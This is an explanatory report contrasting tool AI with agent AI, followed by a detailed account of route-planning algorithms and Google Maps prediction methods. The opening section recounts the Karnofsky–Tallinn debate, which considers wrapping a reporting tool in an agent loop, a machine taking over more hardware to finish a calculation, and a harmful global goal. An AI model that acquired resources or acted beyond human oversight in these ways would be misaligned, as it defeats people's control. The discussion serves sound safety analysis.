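# Tool AI and agent AI in practice, from route planning to research planning

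## What separates a tool from an agent

In artificial intelligence, a tool is a system that computes an answer or a plan, reports it and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. A website that lists the trains to Lyon is a tool. An agent carries out actions, observes the results and chooses further actions without a person at each step. A robot vacuum cleaner that meets a chair leg, turns and carries on is a simple agent.

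Whether a job needs a tool or an agent depends a good deal on when the necessary information becomes available. A route planner can usually find a route using map and traffic data that already exist when someone enters a destination. A chemist looking for a better catalyst has to plan experiments to produce the information, and each result may change what is worth trying next.

The terms "tool AI" and "agent AI" largely go back to a 2011 argument about the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual task. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was examining the institute. He spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported it, and they continued by email for six weeks. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation,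 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

On the telephone Karnofsky argued that anyone who can design a computer to calculate what would follow from different possible actions can also design it to report the calculation and do nothing else. In his emails he compared such a system to Google Maps. A user enters two places and receives instructions with a map of the route. The user can then insist on a certain road, or correct the destination on noticing that the line runs to the wrong town, and the program computes new instructions. Its part ends there. Maps would drive the car only if somebody connected the two, which Karnofsky called "neither easy nor tempting" for a reasonable person. (Engineers have since built self-driving cars, so some people were tempted.)

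A year later, Karnofsky (2012) turned the comparison into a definition in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. As he understood it, Google Maps scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings, look at another route or ignore them all. He thought nearly all software could work this way. Watson, for example, gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it can also display its top candidate answers with their scores and let someone else respond.

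### The search, line by line

On 18 May 2011, Karnofsky sent Tallinn a few lines of pseudocode, an informal program written for people to read, to show what he meant. Suppose a traveller wants the fastest toll-free route to the airport, and there are three options: a toll motorway (35 minutes), a ring road (42 minutes) and a road through the town centre (55 minutes).

1. The opening line turns the user's input into a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Here the rule rewards early arrival and gives any toll road a very low score. Karnofsky assumed that this step would match a person's grasp of what the speaker wants.
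2. The program goes through every action on a list, in this case the three routes. Nothing happens on the road while it does so.
3. For each action, a prediction function estimates the outcome from the stored data: 35, 42 or 55 minutes, toll or no toll.
4. The utility function scores that outcome. If the score beats the best so far, the program keeps the new score and the action that earned it. The ring road wins.
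5. The last line is `report($leading_action)`. It displays the winner, broken into its parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

As a formula, with *A* for the list of actions, *D* for the data, *f* for the prediction function and *U* for the utility function, the program finds

*a*\* = the *a* in *A* for which *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) is highest

and prints *a*\*. Karnofsky thought that only *f* would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn answered that *f* was the part that worried him, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems underneath.

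In Karnofsky's 2012 essay, the definitions of a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose either second step wherever they can separate it from the calculation.

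Changing "report" to "execute" is a small change in the code but a larger one for the user. A traveller who reads the report can still choose the route through the town centre because it passes a bakery and the flight is late. If the program executes the top-scoring route itself, it can account for the bakery only if the utility function already includes it. Executing one action also doesn't meet the full definition of an agent. A program that books the top-scoring flight and shuts down has acted, but it never observes the result.

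The pseudocode also assumes, as Karnofsky stated, that the data and the list of actions stay fixed during the search. This mostly holds for route planning, because the streets exist before the query and the planner can compare them without sending a car down each one. In research the assumption often fails. A laboratory might have 200 candidate compounds and measurements for only 20 of them. A program can rank the other 180 by prediction, but its predictions may be poor for compounds unlike the 20, and the obvious remedy is to measure a few more. The most useful next experiment may then be one with a mediocre expected result but a large effect on what the laboratory does afterwards. The formula doesn't count that effect unless a designer writes it into *U*. The list of actions can also change, since a failed synthesis can suggest a method that nobody had listed.

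Karnofsky treated this problem as a question of safety, after critics told him that a tool would need to gather data to score its options and that gathering data is itself an action. He replied that a tool takes its data as given, perhaps with a small set of safe, predetermined ways to look things up. If more data would help, the tool reports what to collect and why. People could later drop particular steps of human review, once experience had shown that similar proposals worked as intended. A tool can therefore take part in research, but somebody has to spend time on every pass.

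He wrote in the same essay that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He was criticizing the idea of launching a supposedly friendly AGI based on a theory, but the same objection applies to a two-year research plan.

### Tallinn's main loop

Tallinn agreed that a system that only reports was possible, but doubted that it would stay that way. On 13 May he wrote that such a system was unstable because someone could turn it into an agent just by connecting a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. On 25 May he put the point in terms of the pseudocode, asking whether it wouldn't be rather trivial to add a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise an explicit utility function.

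Written out for an ordinary agent, the addition looks like this:

1. Run the search on the current data.
2. Execute the winning action.
3. Observe the result and add it to the data.
4. Go back to the first step.

Nearly all the difficulty of building an agent is in the search, which the tool already does. *AI may pursue goals*, a later essay, describes turning a good planning tool into an agent in the same way, by telling it to keep finding actions that make some goal more likely and to execute them.

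Asked whether this was trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He noted that a master program that can only send data might accomplish less than an able-bodied person with money, although he thought the arguments that a very intelligent one would get around this limit were probably correct. His reservation seems right for everyday systems. The loop takes a few lines of code, but its "execute" step needs something to act through and its "observe" step needs something to measure with. A program that orders office supplies already has both, while one that runs chemistry experiments needs pumps, instruments and somebody to refill the bottles.

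Most of their remaining disagreement was about how people would behave, and neither had data that could settle it. Tallinn expected competing groups to come under pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought that even a greedy owner would prefer to read the output and act on it than to let the system act on its own. By late June, Karnofsky attributed their differences mainly to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would use such a system. Tallinn was not much interested in that diagnosis. He put the probability that the first AGI would be a tool without side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI, at less than 10 percent and probably less than 1 percent.

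### Loops, rounds, plans and policies

An agent's loop is the cycle of acting, observing the result and choosing the next action. For example, a baker with an unfamiliar oven bakes a tray of biscuits, looks at the colour, turns the heat down and bakes another. Each pass through the loop is called a round, so baking one tray and looking at it is one round. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, describes feedback loops similarly, as trying something, seeing how it goes, making small adjustments and trying again many times.

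A fixed plan is a list of steps completed before the first step is taken. Printed directions to a wedding are a fixed plan, because they stay the same even if a bridge on the route is closed. A policy is a rule that gives the next step for each thing the traveller might observe on the way. For example, a policy might be to take the bus if the 8.10 train is late, and to call a taxi if the bus is full. A policy can also be written in full before the journey starts, but the traveller has to check what has happened before each step.

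A tool can report a policy as well as a fixed plan, and a person can follow it. A single answer can therefore serve some tasks in which conditions change along the way, provided that its author can work out a response to everything that might happen. This can take a lot of work, because ten rounds with three possible results each allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different histories, and most laboratory results are measured numbers with far more than three possible values. Sometimes a short rule covers every case, as a thermostat's does. When no short rule is enough, a loop has the advantage of computing only the next step, for the history that actually occurred.

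A person can also run a loop. The baker does, and so does a driver who queries a route planner again after every wrong turn.

### Searching, acting and lasting goals

Much of the confusion over the word "agent" comes from treating searching, acting and having a lasting goal as one property. Searching means comparing options and picking the best. Google Maps does this and only displays the result. Acting means changing something outside the calculation, and it can involve hardly any search. A reader's comment under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives the example of scripts that check servers and send an email under certain conditions. A lasting goal is an objective that outlives the present task and shapes what the system does next. A route query's objective ends once the answer is on the screen. A robot that adjusts its path while cleaning a room may also have no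 objective that carries over to the next day.

Karnofsky denied in his essay that Maps has a utility it seeks to maximise, yet his pseudocode opens with a utility function. The two are consistent because the function only ranks routes for one query. No function ranks the possible displays by what they would lead the user to do, and he argued that there is therefore no reason to expect trickery.

Tallinn suspected that a powerful enough machine would start to act as part of its search, for instance by taking over more hardware to finish a hard calculation. Karnofsky saw prediction as ordinary calculation, in which a computer compares courses of action by estimating their consequences without performing them. Tallinn's worry matters little for a route planner but more for a research system whose predictions improve when it runs experiments, because its designers may well want it to act in order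 to predict. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* records two further replies to Karnofsky. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute held that tool AI is not trivial to build, and the essayist Gwern held that systems limited to computation would be less intelligent and less efficient.

"Agent" describes how people use a system as well as how they build it. Watson was the same program whether it played the quiz or displayed its candidate answers. A large language model, a program that generates text, works as a tool when it answers a question in a chat window. Developers turn the same model into an agent by adding a loop that carries out the commands in its output and feeds back the results. In this report, the software that the agent calls, such as a database search or a calculator, is a "program", because "tool" is reserved for systems that report and stop.

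Tallinn brought into the exchange a classification from *Superintelligence*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, adds that each type could more or less emulate the others, so the types differ less in ability than in how people keep control of them. The guide also separates goal-directedness from oversight, which is how much continuing say people have. For example, a genie that describes what it will do before doing it leaves room for an approval step, where the user accepts, changes or rejects the proposal.

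How a program is built still limits how it can be used. Karnofsky's 2012 argument depended on a program whose calculation can be separated from its execution. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, and the training can produce a program that goes straight from observation to action, with no list of predicted outcomes for a person to read. Karnofsky wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the personal document that his 2016 post summarises, that this method might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, which he had earlier thought unlikely. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but thought it more likely than before to prove infeasible.

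## How a route planner answers a query

Route planners keep the calculation apart from the driving, as Karnofsky's definition of a tool requires. Suppose that someone at home asks for the fastest way to the station by car. The planner already stores the road network as a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. In the simplest version each point is a junction and each link is a stretch of road with a travel time. A small town might have six junctions and eight two-way roads:

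| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Home–Bridge | 2 |
| Home–Market | 4 |
| Home–Quarry | 5 |
| Bridge–Market | 1 |
| Bridge–Church | 8 |
| Market–Church | 5 |
| Market–Station | 9 |
| Church–Station | 3 |

Karnofsky's pseudocode goes through every action on a list. This works for three routes to an airport, but a city has far too many possible routes to list. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that Google Maps doesn't check them all, and wrote that he would start from a standard search method such as A*. A* is a variant of a method Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959.

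### Dijkstra's algorithm by hand

For each junction, the program keeps the shortest time from the start that it has found so far. Home begins at 0 and everything else at infinity. The program then picks the junction with the lowest time among those it hasn't yet dealt with, and checks whether going through it gives a shorter time to any neighbour. In the vocabulary of Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, a survey of the field, it "scans" the junction. If *d* is the best time so far and *ℓ*(*u*, *v*) is the travel time from junction *u* to its neighbour *v*, scanning *u* means setting

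*d*(*v*) = the smaller of *d*(*v*) and *d*(*u*) + *ℓ*(*u*, *v*)

for every neighbour. In the small town, the times develop like this:

| Junction scanned | Bridge | Market | Quarry | Church | Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (0) | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| Bridge (2) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | – |
| Market (3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Quarry (5) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Church (8) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
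| Station (11) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Market's time starts at 4 minutes by the direct road and drops to 3 once the program has scanned Bridge. The station's time is 12 minutes at first, but the program can't stop there, because Church still has a lower time and might lead to a faster route. Going through Church cuts the station's time to 11 minutes. The program records which junction gave each place its lowest time, so it can trace back from the station to recover the route: Home, Bridge, Market, Church, Station.

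Because travel times are never negative, the method can find the best route without listing the alternatives. When it is about to scan Market, 3 minutes from Home, every other unscanned junction is at least 5 minutes from Home, so no detour through one of them could reach Market sooner.

Scanning the junctions in order of distance means keeping them sorted, which takes time on a large graph. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, gave the first method with a better guaranteed running time than Dijkstra's for graphs that have one-way links and few links per junction. For *n* junctions and *m* links, its running time grows no faster than *m* log^(2/3) *n*, compared with *m* + *n* log *n* for Dijkstra's. The advantage is theoretical so far. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis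 of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, implemented the new method and found Dijkstra's three to four times faster in every test, including on American road networks. They estimated that a graph would need vastly more than 10⁶⁷ junctions before their main version of the new method was faster. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) lowers the theoretical bound further for graphs in which every link works in both directions.

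### Estimating the distance that remains

Dijkstra's algorithm scanned Quarry, a dead end in the wrong direction, because Quarry is close to Home. A* avoids some of this unnecessary scanning by adding an estimate of the remaining travel time. One simple estimate is the straight-line distance to the destination divided by the highest speed on the network. Suppose this gives 8 minutes for Home, 7 for Bridge, 6 for Market, 2 for Church, 12 for Quarry and 0 for the station itself.

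The program now scans junctions in order of the time so far plus the estimate. Market comes to 3 + 6 = 9, Church to 8 + 2 = 10 and the station to 11 + 0 = 11. Quarry comes to 5 + 12 = 17, so the program reaches the station and stops before scanning Quarry. It finds the same route with five scans instead of six. This method is guaranteed to find the best route as long as the estimates of two neighbouring junctions never differ by more than the travel time between them. An estimate that is too high could make the program return a worse route.

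According to Bast and colleagues, the straight-line estimate saves little or nothing on real roads when the goal is the shortest time. The estimate has to use motorway speed everywhere, including on farm tracks. A better estimate uses landmarks, which are a few fixed junctions. The program stores the travel times to and from each landmark in advance. If a junction is 50 minutes from a landmark, and the destination is 20 minutes from the same landmark, the trip from the junction to the destination must take at least 30 minutes. Otherwise a driver could reach the landmark in under 50 minutes by going through the destination.

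Bast and colleagues report that all the leading road-planning methods find exact shortest paths. Road planners therefore don't need the weighted version of A* that Yudkowsky suggested as a fallback in case A* was too slow. Weighted A* guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one.

### Shortcuts on a continental map

The standard test map for these methods is the road network of Western Europe, with 18 million junctions and 42.5 million one-way links. For an average query, Dijkstra's algorithm scans about 9.3 million of these junctions and takes 2.2 seconds. Searching from both ends at once roughly halves the work. Contraction hierarchies, which Robert Geisberger and colleagues proposed in 2008, reduce the work much further. The method relies on long trips mostly converging on a small network of major roads.

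Before any query arrives, the program ranks the junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. Whenever a removal would break a fastest route between two neighbours, the program adds a shortcut with the same travel time. To find out whether it needs one, it runs a small Dijkstra search for another route that is at least as fast, a step that *Space-Efficient, Fast and Exact Routing in Time-Dependent Road Networks* (2019) calls a witness search. In the small town it might go like this:

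1. Quarry has only one neighbour, so nothing passes through it. The program removes it and adds nothing.
2. Bridge lies on the fastest way from Home to Market, which takes 3 minutes against 4 by the direct road. The program removes Bridge and adds a 3-minute shortcut from Home to Market. It adds none from Home to Church, because the way through Market is faster than the way over the bridge.
3. Church lies on the fastest way from Market to the station, at 8 minutes against 9. The program removes it and adds an 8-minute shortcut.
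4. Home, Station and Market remain, and Market ranks highest.

The query then runs two searches, one forwards from Home and one backwards from the station, and both may only move to more important junctions. Each has a single link to follow, and they meet at Market. Market is 3 minutes from Home, and the station is 8 minutes from Market, so the total is 11 minutes, as before. Each shortcut stores the junction it skips, so the program can expand the two shortcuts into the full route through Bridge and Church.

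This saves three scans on a map of six junctions. Bast and colleagues measured the following averages for Western Europe on one core of a server that was ordinary at the time. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| Method | Preparation | Memory | Junctions scanned | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | none | 0.4 GiB | 9,326,696 | 2,195,080 µs |
| Dijkstra from both ends | none | 0.4 GiB | 4,914,804 | 1,205,660 µs |
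| Contraction hierarchies | 5 minutes | 0.4 GiB | 280 | 110 µs |
| Hub labels | 37 minutes | 18.8 GiB | – | 0.56 µs |
| Table of every pair | 145.5 hours | 1.2 million GiB | – | 0.06 µs |

Contraction hierarchies are therefore about 20,000 times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, after five minutes of preparation. Hub labels are faster still because they store each junction's travel times to a well-chosen set of other junctions, so a query only has to compare two lists. The last row shows a hypothetical method that stores every answer in advance, which would take more than a petabyte of memory.

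These times are for random pairs of junctions, which are mostly far apart, and cover only computing the travel time. Listing the roads adds about a tenth of a millisecond. Accounting for turns can add more. Adding a 100-second penalty for every U-turn raised the average query time with contraction hierarchies from 0.11 milliseconds to 0.20 or 2.27, depending on how the graph stored the turns.

Traffic is a more serious problem, because the shortcuts contain travel times, which a jam can make wrong. One method, called Customizable Route Planning, deals with this by splitting the preparation in two. The program first divides the map into cells and places the shortcuts using only the road layout. This step is slow, but it rarely has to be repeated because the layout seldom changes. When travel times change, the program updates the times in the same shortcuts, which took about 370 milliseconds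 for all of Western Europe on a 12-core server. Queries took 1.65 milliseconds. Contraction hierarchies can work the same way, and *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2025), a survey with new experiments, found them still competitive. *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024) lists Google Maps among the systems that use contraction hierarchies.

### Where the travel times come from

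The search is exact only for the travel times in the graph, and the road from Church to the station doesn't always take 3 minutes. A planner can estimate a road's travel time from current speeds, from speeds at the same hour in past weeks, or from both. For a long trip, it also has to predict what traffic will be like when the driver reaches the last roads.

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Google was using in 2021 to predict arrival times, which is its best-documented one (ETA stands for estimated time of arrival). Another part of Maps proposes a route, and this system estimates how long it will take.

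The system groups road segments, on average 50 to 100 metres long, into chains of about 20, called supersegments, that follow common routes. For each segment it has the length, the type of road, live speeds from the last half-hour or so, and average speeds over the past 17 weeks for the same time of day and day of the week. A graph neural network uses this data to predict travel time. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit examples, in this case real trips over the same roads. A graph neural network also lets linked points, here the road segments, exchange information. The network twice updates its description of every segment using the descriptions of the neighbouring ones, so a queue further along can affect the estimate for the road leading up to it. It then produces one travel time for the whole supersegment, because adding up 20 separate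 predictions would also add up their errors.

Google trained separate models for departure now and in 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. For a route with several supersegments, the program uses the predicted travel time for the first to estimate when the driver will reach the second. Suppose the first takes 8 minutes, and the second would take 5 minutes if entered now but 7 minutes if entered in 10 minutes. The program interpolates between the two predictions and gets 6.6 minutes for the second.

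The servers looked up the predictions in a shared table covering about a million supersegments, because running the network for every query would have been too slow and too expensive. The team tried refreshing the table every 15 seconds and found no measurable loss of accuracy with intervals of up to two minutes.

In cities like Sydney, the new system produced over 40 percent fewer "negative ETA outcomes", which are trips on which the error exceeds some threshold, than Google's previous system. This doesn't mean that the average error fell by 40 percent. The previous system used linear regression, a simpler statistical method, on each segment separately.

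The paper's other tests help explain why the predictions improved. They measure root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. On New York supersegments, live speeds alone had an error of 42 seconds for immediate departure, and past averages had 48. For departure an hour later, past averages did better, with 52 seconds against 70 for live speeds. The graph network, which uses both, had errors of 37 and 47 seconds. On whole trips in New York during one week of January 2021, its error was 119 seconds, against 130 for live speeds. A neural network that ignored how the segments connect had an error of 120 seconds, so the graph contributed only about a second.

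Google has since published changes to other parts of the prediction. *How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps* (Ahmadian, 2025) describes separate predictions for carpool lanes, also called high-occupancy vehicle (HOV) lanes. On one stretch of motorway near Seattle, rush-hour traffic averaged 65 miles per hour in these lanes and 25 in the others, so a single average speed would have been wrong for nearly everyone. Google had no record of which lane each car had used, so it inferred this from the car's speed and approximate position across the road, then trained the separate predictions. It reports 75 percent better arrival-time accuracy for drivers who use the feature, though the post doesn't define the measure. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) puts the live data at more than 5 million traffic updates a second and 10 million driver reports a day. Neither post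 mentions the 2021 network, so it is unclear whether Google still uses it.

### Learning what drivers prefer

Many drivers don't take the fastest route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) found that, for Google Maps users worldwide, the predicted fastest route exactly matched the route the driver took on only 39 percent of car trips. Adding penalties that engineers had set by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 43 percent. The researchers wanted to learn the penalties from the routes drivers chose.

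Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, turns ordinary reinforcement learning around. Instead of starting with rewards and looking for behaviour that earns them, the program starts with behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. For routes, the reward is just a cost with a minus sign. Suppose most people in the small town dislike the narrow bridge and take the direct road to Market, reaching the station in 12 minutes instead of 11. A simple version of the learning would work as follows:

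1. The program finds the best route under its current costs, which goes over the bridge.
2. It compares this route with the one the driver took.
3. It raises the cost of Home–Bridge and Bridge–Market, which only its own route used, and lowers the cost of Home–Market, which only the driver used.
4. It repeats this for many trips, until its routes match the drivers' as well as they can.

In the process, the costs change from minutes to a mixture of time and whatever else the drivers cared about, and nobody has to identify what that was.

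Drivers are inconsistent, so their trips don't perfectly reflect their preferences. One well-known method allows for this by giving every possible path a probability, with better paths more likely, but this takes a lot of computing. Barnes and colleagues used probabilities for a limited number of steps, then assumed the driver took the best path from there, found with Dijkstra's algorithm. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 percent faster than with probabilities for the whole route.

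The researchers trained their models on 110 million trips and tested them on 10 million others, all from the same two weeks. The largest model had 360 million adjustable numbers, including one for every road segment. This level of detail exposed mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road, so the model learned a large correction in the road's favour.

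The learned costs matched the driver's exact route on 49.6 percent of car trips, up from 42.8 percent with the hand-set penalties. The paper reports this as a 15.9 percent improvement, and gives 24.1 percent for mopeds and scooters, which the team tested in fewer cities. Exact match is a strict measure, since one different side street counts as a failure. The gain for cars was smaller when measured by how much the routes overlapped, from 69 to 72 percent. Little of the improvement came from the new training method, since the best older method came within half a percent when it used the same large model. The trips came from people navigating with Maps, so Maps had presumably suggested many of the routes the program learned from.

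The researchers trained a model to learn the cost of each road segment rather than a policy that gives the next turn at every junction. A learned cost needs calculating only once per segment, so the servers can store it, build contraction hierarchies from it and run an ordinary fast search when a query arrives. A policy would have had to run for each query and again for each step of the route, which the researchers considered too slow for many online services. The planner remains a tool, because learning changes the costs in the graph and the program still reports one finished route.

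*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still lists the study among the large-scale uses of the method. Google's more recent publications describe other ways of setting the costs. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) explains that Maps finds fuel-efficient routes using models of energy use for petrol, diesel, hybrid and electric vehicles. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports an experiment in ten American cities in which Google raised the perceived cost of about 100 busy road segments per city on alternate days, to see whether this would ease congestion. With no change in drivers' requests, the higher costs altered the recommended route on fewer than 2 percent of trips, those with another route of similar cost.

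### Why one answer is enough

When the person at home asks for a route to the station, the planner already has nearly all the information it needs: the roads, the shortcuts and a recent table of predicted times. Collecting this information is expensive, but that happens before the query, which requires no new measurements. Boeing and Zhou (2026), in *Travel Time Prediction from Sparse Open Data*, built a free model for Los Angeles because accurate driving times otherwise require special data or a paid service that becomes too expensive for thousands or millions of trips. Live traffic data may also matter less than it seems. *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (2026) used a year of travel times from about 5,000 road segments in Seoul and found that routes planned on predicted times were nearly as fast as routes planned on live ones,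 though it warns that a good average can hide a few very long delays.

The goal is also easy to state, because the program can turn a destination and a few settings into one cost for each road and add the costs up. To avoid tolls, it gives toll roads a very high cost or removes them. A preference between cheap and fast routes can be a single number α, with the program minimising α × time + (1 − α) × money. A planner can also search for the best stop along the way, such as the bakery in the airport trip. Other requests are harder to handle. If the user wants to see every route that no other route beats in all respects, the list can grow exponentially with the size of the map. And no cost per road can express a wish for a long scenic drive with varied scenery.

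The program compares the candidate routes by adding up stored travel times, four for the route over the bridge and three for the route by the direct road to Market. These times are predictions based on other drivers' trips, so the program doesn't need to try the routes itself. The sums will be somewhat wrong, but an error only matters if it changes which route comes first. In the small town, the route over the bridge is predicted to be one minute faster than the next best. If the bridge turns out to be 90 seconds slower than predicted, a driver who follows the advice loses half a minute.

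At 110 microseconds per search, one processor core could in principle answer about 9,000 queries a second, whereas plain Dijkstra would need more than two seconds for each. A fast answer also fits current traffic, which barely changes in a few milliseconds, while a route that took an hour to calculate would fit the traffic of an hour ago. Speed also lets users start with a vague request and refine it once they see the results. Maps now shows what an alternative route would gain and lose, such as less traffic for a longer trip, and someone who had ruled out tolls can allow them and search again.

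Most mistakes also do little harm. If the destination was wrong, a second search takes no more work than the first. Drivers sometimes follow bad directions into serious trouble, but more often they miss a turn, and the planner can run the same search again from wherever they are. A driver who misses the turn for Market at the bridge and continues to Church reaches the station in 13 minutes instead of 11.

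## What happens after the route is shown

Traffic keeps changing after the driver sets off. A driver who checks the route again on the way is running a loop in which the phone gets new traffic data and repeats the search, and the driver acts on the result. Checking again is useful only if the result can still change the route.

Suppose a driver will soon reach a junction and must choose between a highway and a side road. The highway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2, and the side road always takes 30. A driver who has to decide before leaving home can expect the highway to take

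0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes

on average. The best fixed plan is therefore to take the highway every time and put up with the jams. If the phone shows the state of the highway before the junction, the driver can take the side road on bad days, and the average becomes

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes.

The 6-minute difference is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the driver learns something before choosing. It is never negative in a case like this, because the driver can ignore the news. It can easily be zero, for example if the side road takes an hour, so that nobody would use it even during a jam, or if the report arrives after the junction.

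An imperfect traffic report still saves time. Suppose it is right nine times out of ten, whether the highway is clear or jammed. A driver who follows it gets a clear highway on 72 percent of trips, runs into an unreported jam on 2 percent and takes the side road on the other 26 percent. The average trip takes 23.4 minutes, so the report saves 4.6 of the 6 minutes that a perfect one would save.

Navigation apps work much like this. According to *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022), they estimate congestion from the speeds and locations of all the devices they monitor, and may suggest a new route when the current one slows down badly. Waze, which Google owns, changes the route automatically during the drive, and does so more readily than Google Maps, according to BGR's *8 Reasons Waze Is Better (And Worse) Than Google Maps*. But it changes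 only the line on the screen, so it can save the 6 minutes while the driver still steers the car.

The planner also doesn't need to send out a car to test the highway, because the phones of drivers in the jam already measure the traffic there. A chemist's next experiment is rarely one that thousands of other people are already running. The planner does need some drivers to stay on the highway, because if they all took the side road, it couldn't detect that the jam had cleared.

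### Roads that may be closed

With one junction, the policy is simply to take the highway if it is clear and the side road if it isn't. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis studied the problem for whole maps in *Shortest Paths Without a Map* (1991). This problem is called the Canadian traveller problem, supposedly after drivers in Canada who found roads blocked by snow. In the version in *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015), the traveller has a complete map, with the length of every road and the probability that it is open. Each road stays open or blocked for the whole trip, but the traveller learns which only on reaching one end of it. The task is to find the policy with the lowest expected distance.

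The small town with the station shows what makes this different from an ordinary search. From Market, the way through Church takes 8 minutes and the direct road takes 9. Suppose snow blocks the road from Church to the station with probability *p*. A driver who finds it blocked has already spent 5 minutes getting to Church, and needs 5 more to return to Market and 9 for the direct road, or 19 in all. The way through Church therefore takes

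8(1 − *p*) + 19*p* = 8 + 11*p* minutes

on average, which is more than 9 as soon as *p* exceeds 1/11. A 10 percent risk of snow is enough to make the direct road the better choice. If a phone shows the closure while the driver is still at Market, the average falls to 8.1 minutes.

The calculation is easy for one doubtful road. With 20, each may be known to be open, known to be blocked or not yet seen, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states of knowledge. The best next turn may differ in each. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023) cites a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But the proof is about the worst maps, so some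 methods, including ones that simulate random trips, may still find good policies on many others.

There is also a limit to what any method can guarantee. If *k* + 1 separate roads of equal length lead to the same town, and *k* of them are blocked at the far end, an unlucky driver goes up and back *k* times before finding the open road. The whole trip is then 2*k* + 1 times the necessary distance. The same paper reports that some methods never do worse than this, and that no method without random choices can guarantee better. With two closures, the guarantee is five times the necessary distance.

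A driver with a phone can mostly avoid the problem by querying again, since each query only has to deal with the situation that has arisen. The phone also reports many closures long before the driver could see them, which removes much of the Canadian traveller's difficulty. Where there are plenty of roads, finding a closure late usually means a short detour.

Querying again can still fall short of the best policy. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* notes that a natural greedy strategy, which plans using only the blockages found so far, can do exponentially badly as the number of blockages grows. The highway example shows a milder form of this weakness. Suppose there is also a back road that leaves from home, never passes the junction and always takes 25 minutes. A planner that ranks fixed routes by their average time will choose it over the highway, which averages 28. Driving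 to the junction and checking the phone there would take 22 minutes on average. The planner loses 3 minutes on average because it doesn't count the benefit of being able to choose a route at the junction.

### When everyone takes the shortcut

In these examples, the driver's choice has no effect on the traffic. This is a fair assumption for one driver but not for thousands who get the same advice. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer, even if each driver picks the fastest route.

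Suppose 4,000 drivers want to go from Start to End. One route passes through A and the other through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now someone builds a link from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives after about 40 minutes, 25 minutes faster than before. Others follow, and once all 4,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the whole trip takes 80. Nobody can do better by going back to an old route, which would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

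A route planner that shows each driver the fastest route would be right every time and still leave everyone 15 minutes worse off than before. Closing the link would restore the 65 minutes. A planner that could assign routes to everybody would do very slightly better by keeping the link open and letting 500 drivers use it:

| Situation | Drivers on the link | Their time | Everyone else's time | Average |
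|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| Each driver takes the fastest route | 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |
| Lowest average for all | 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |

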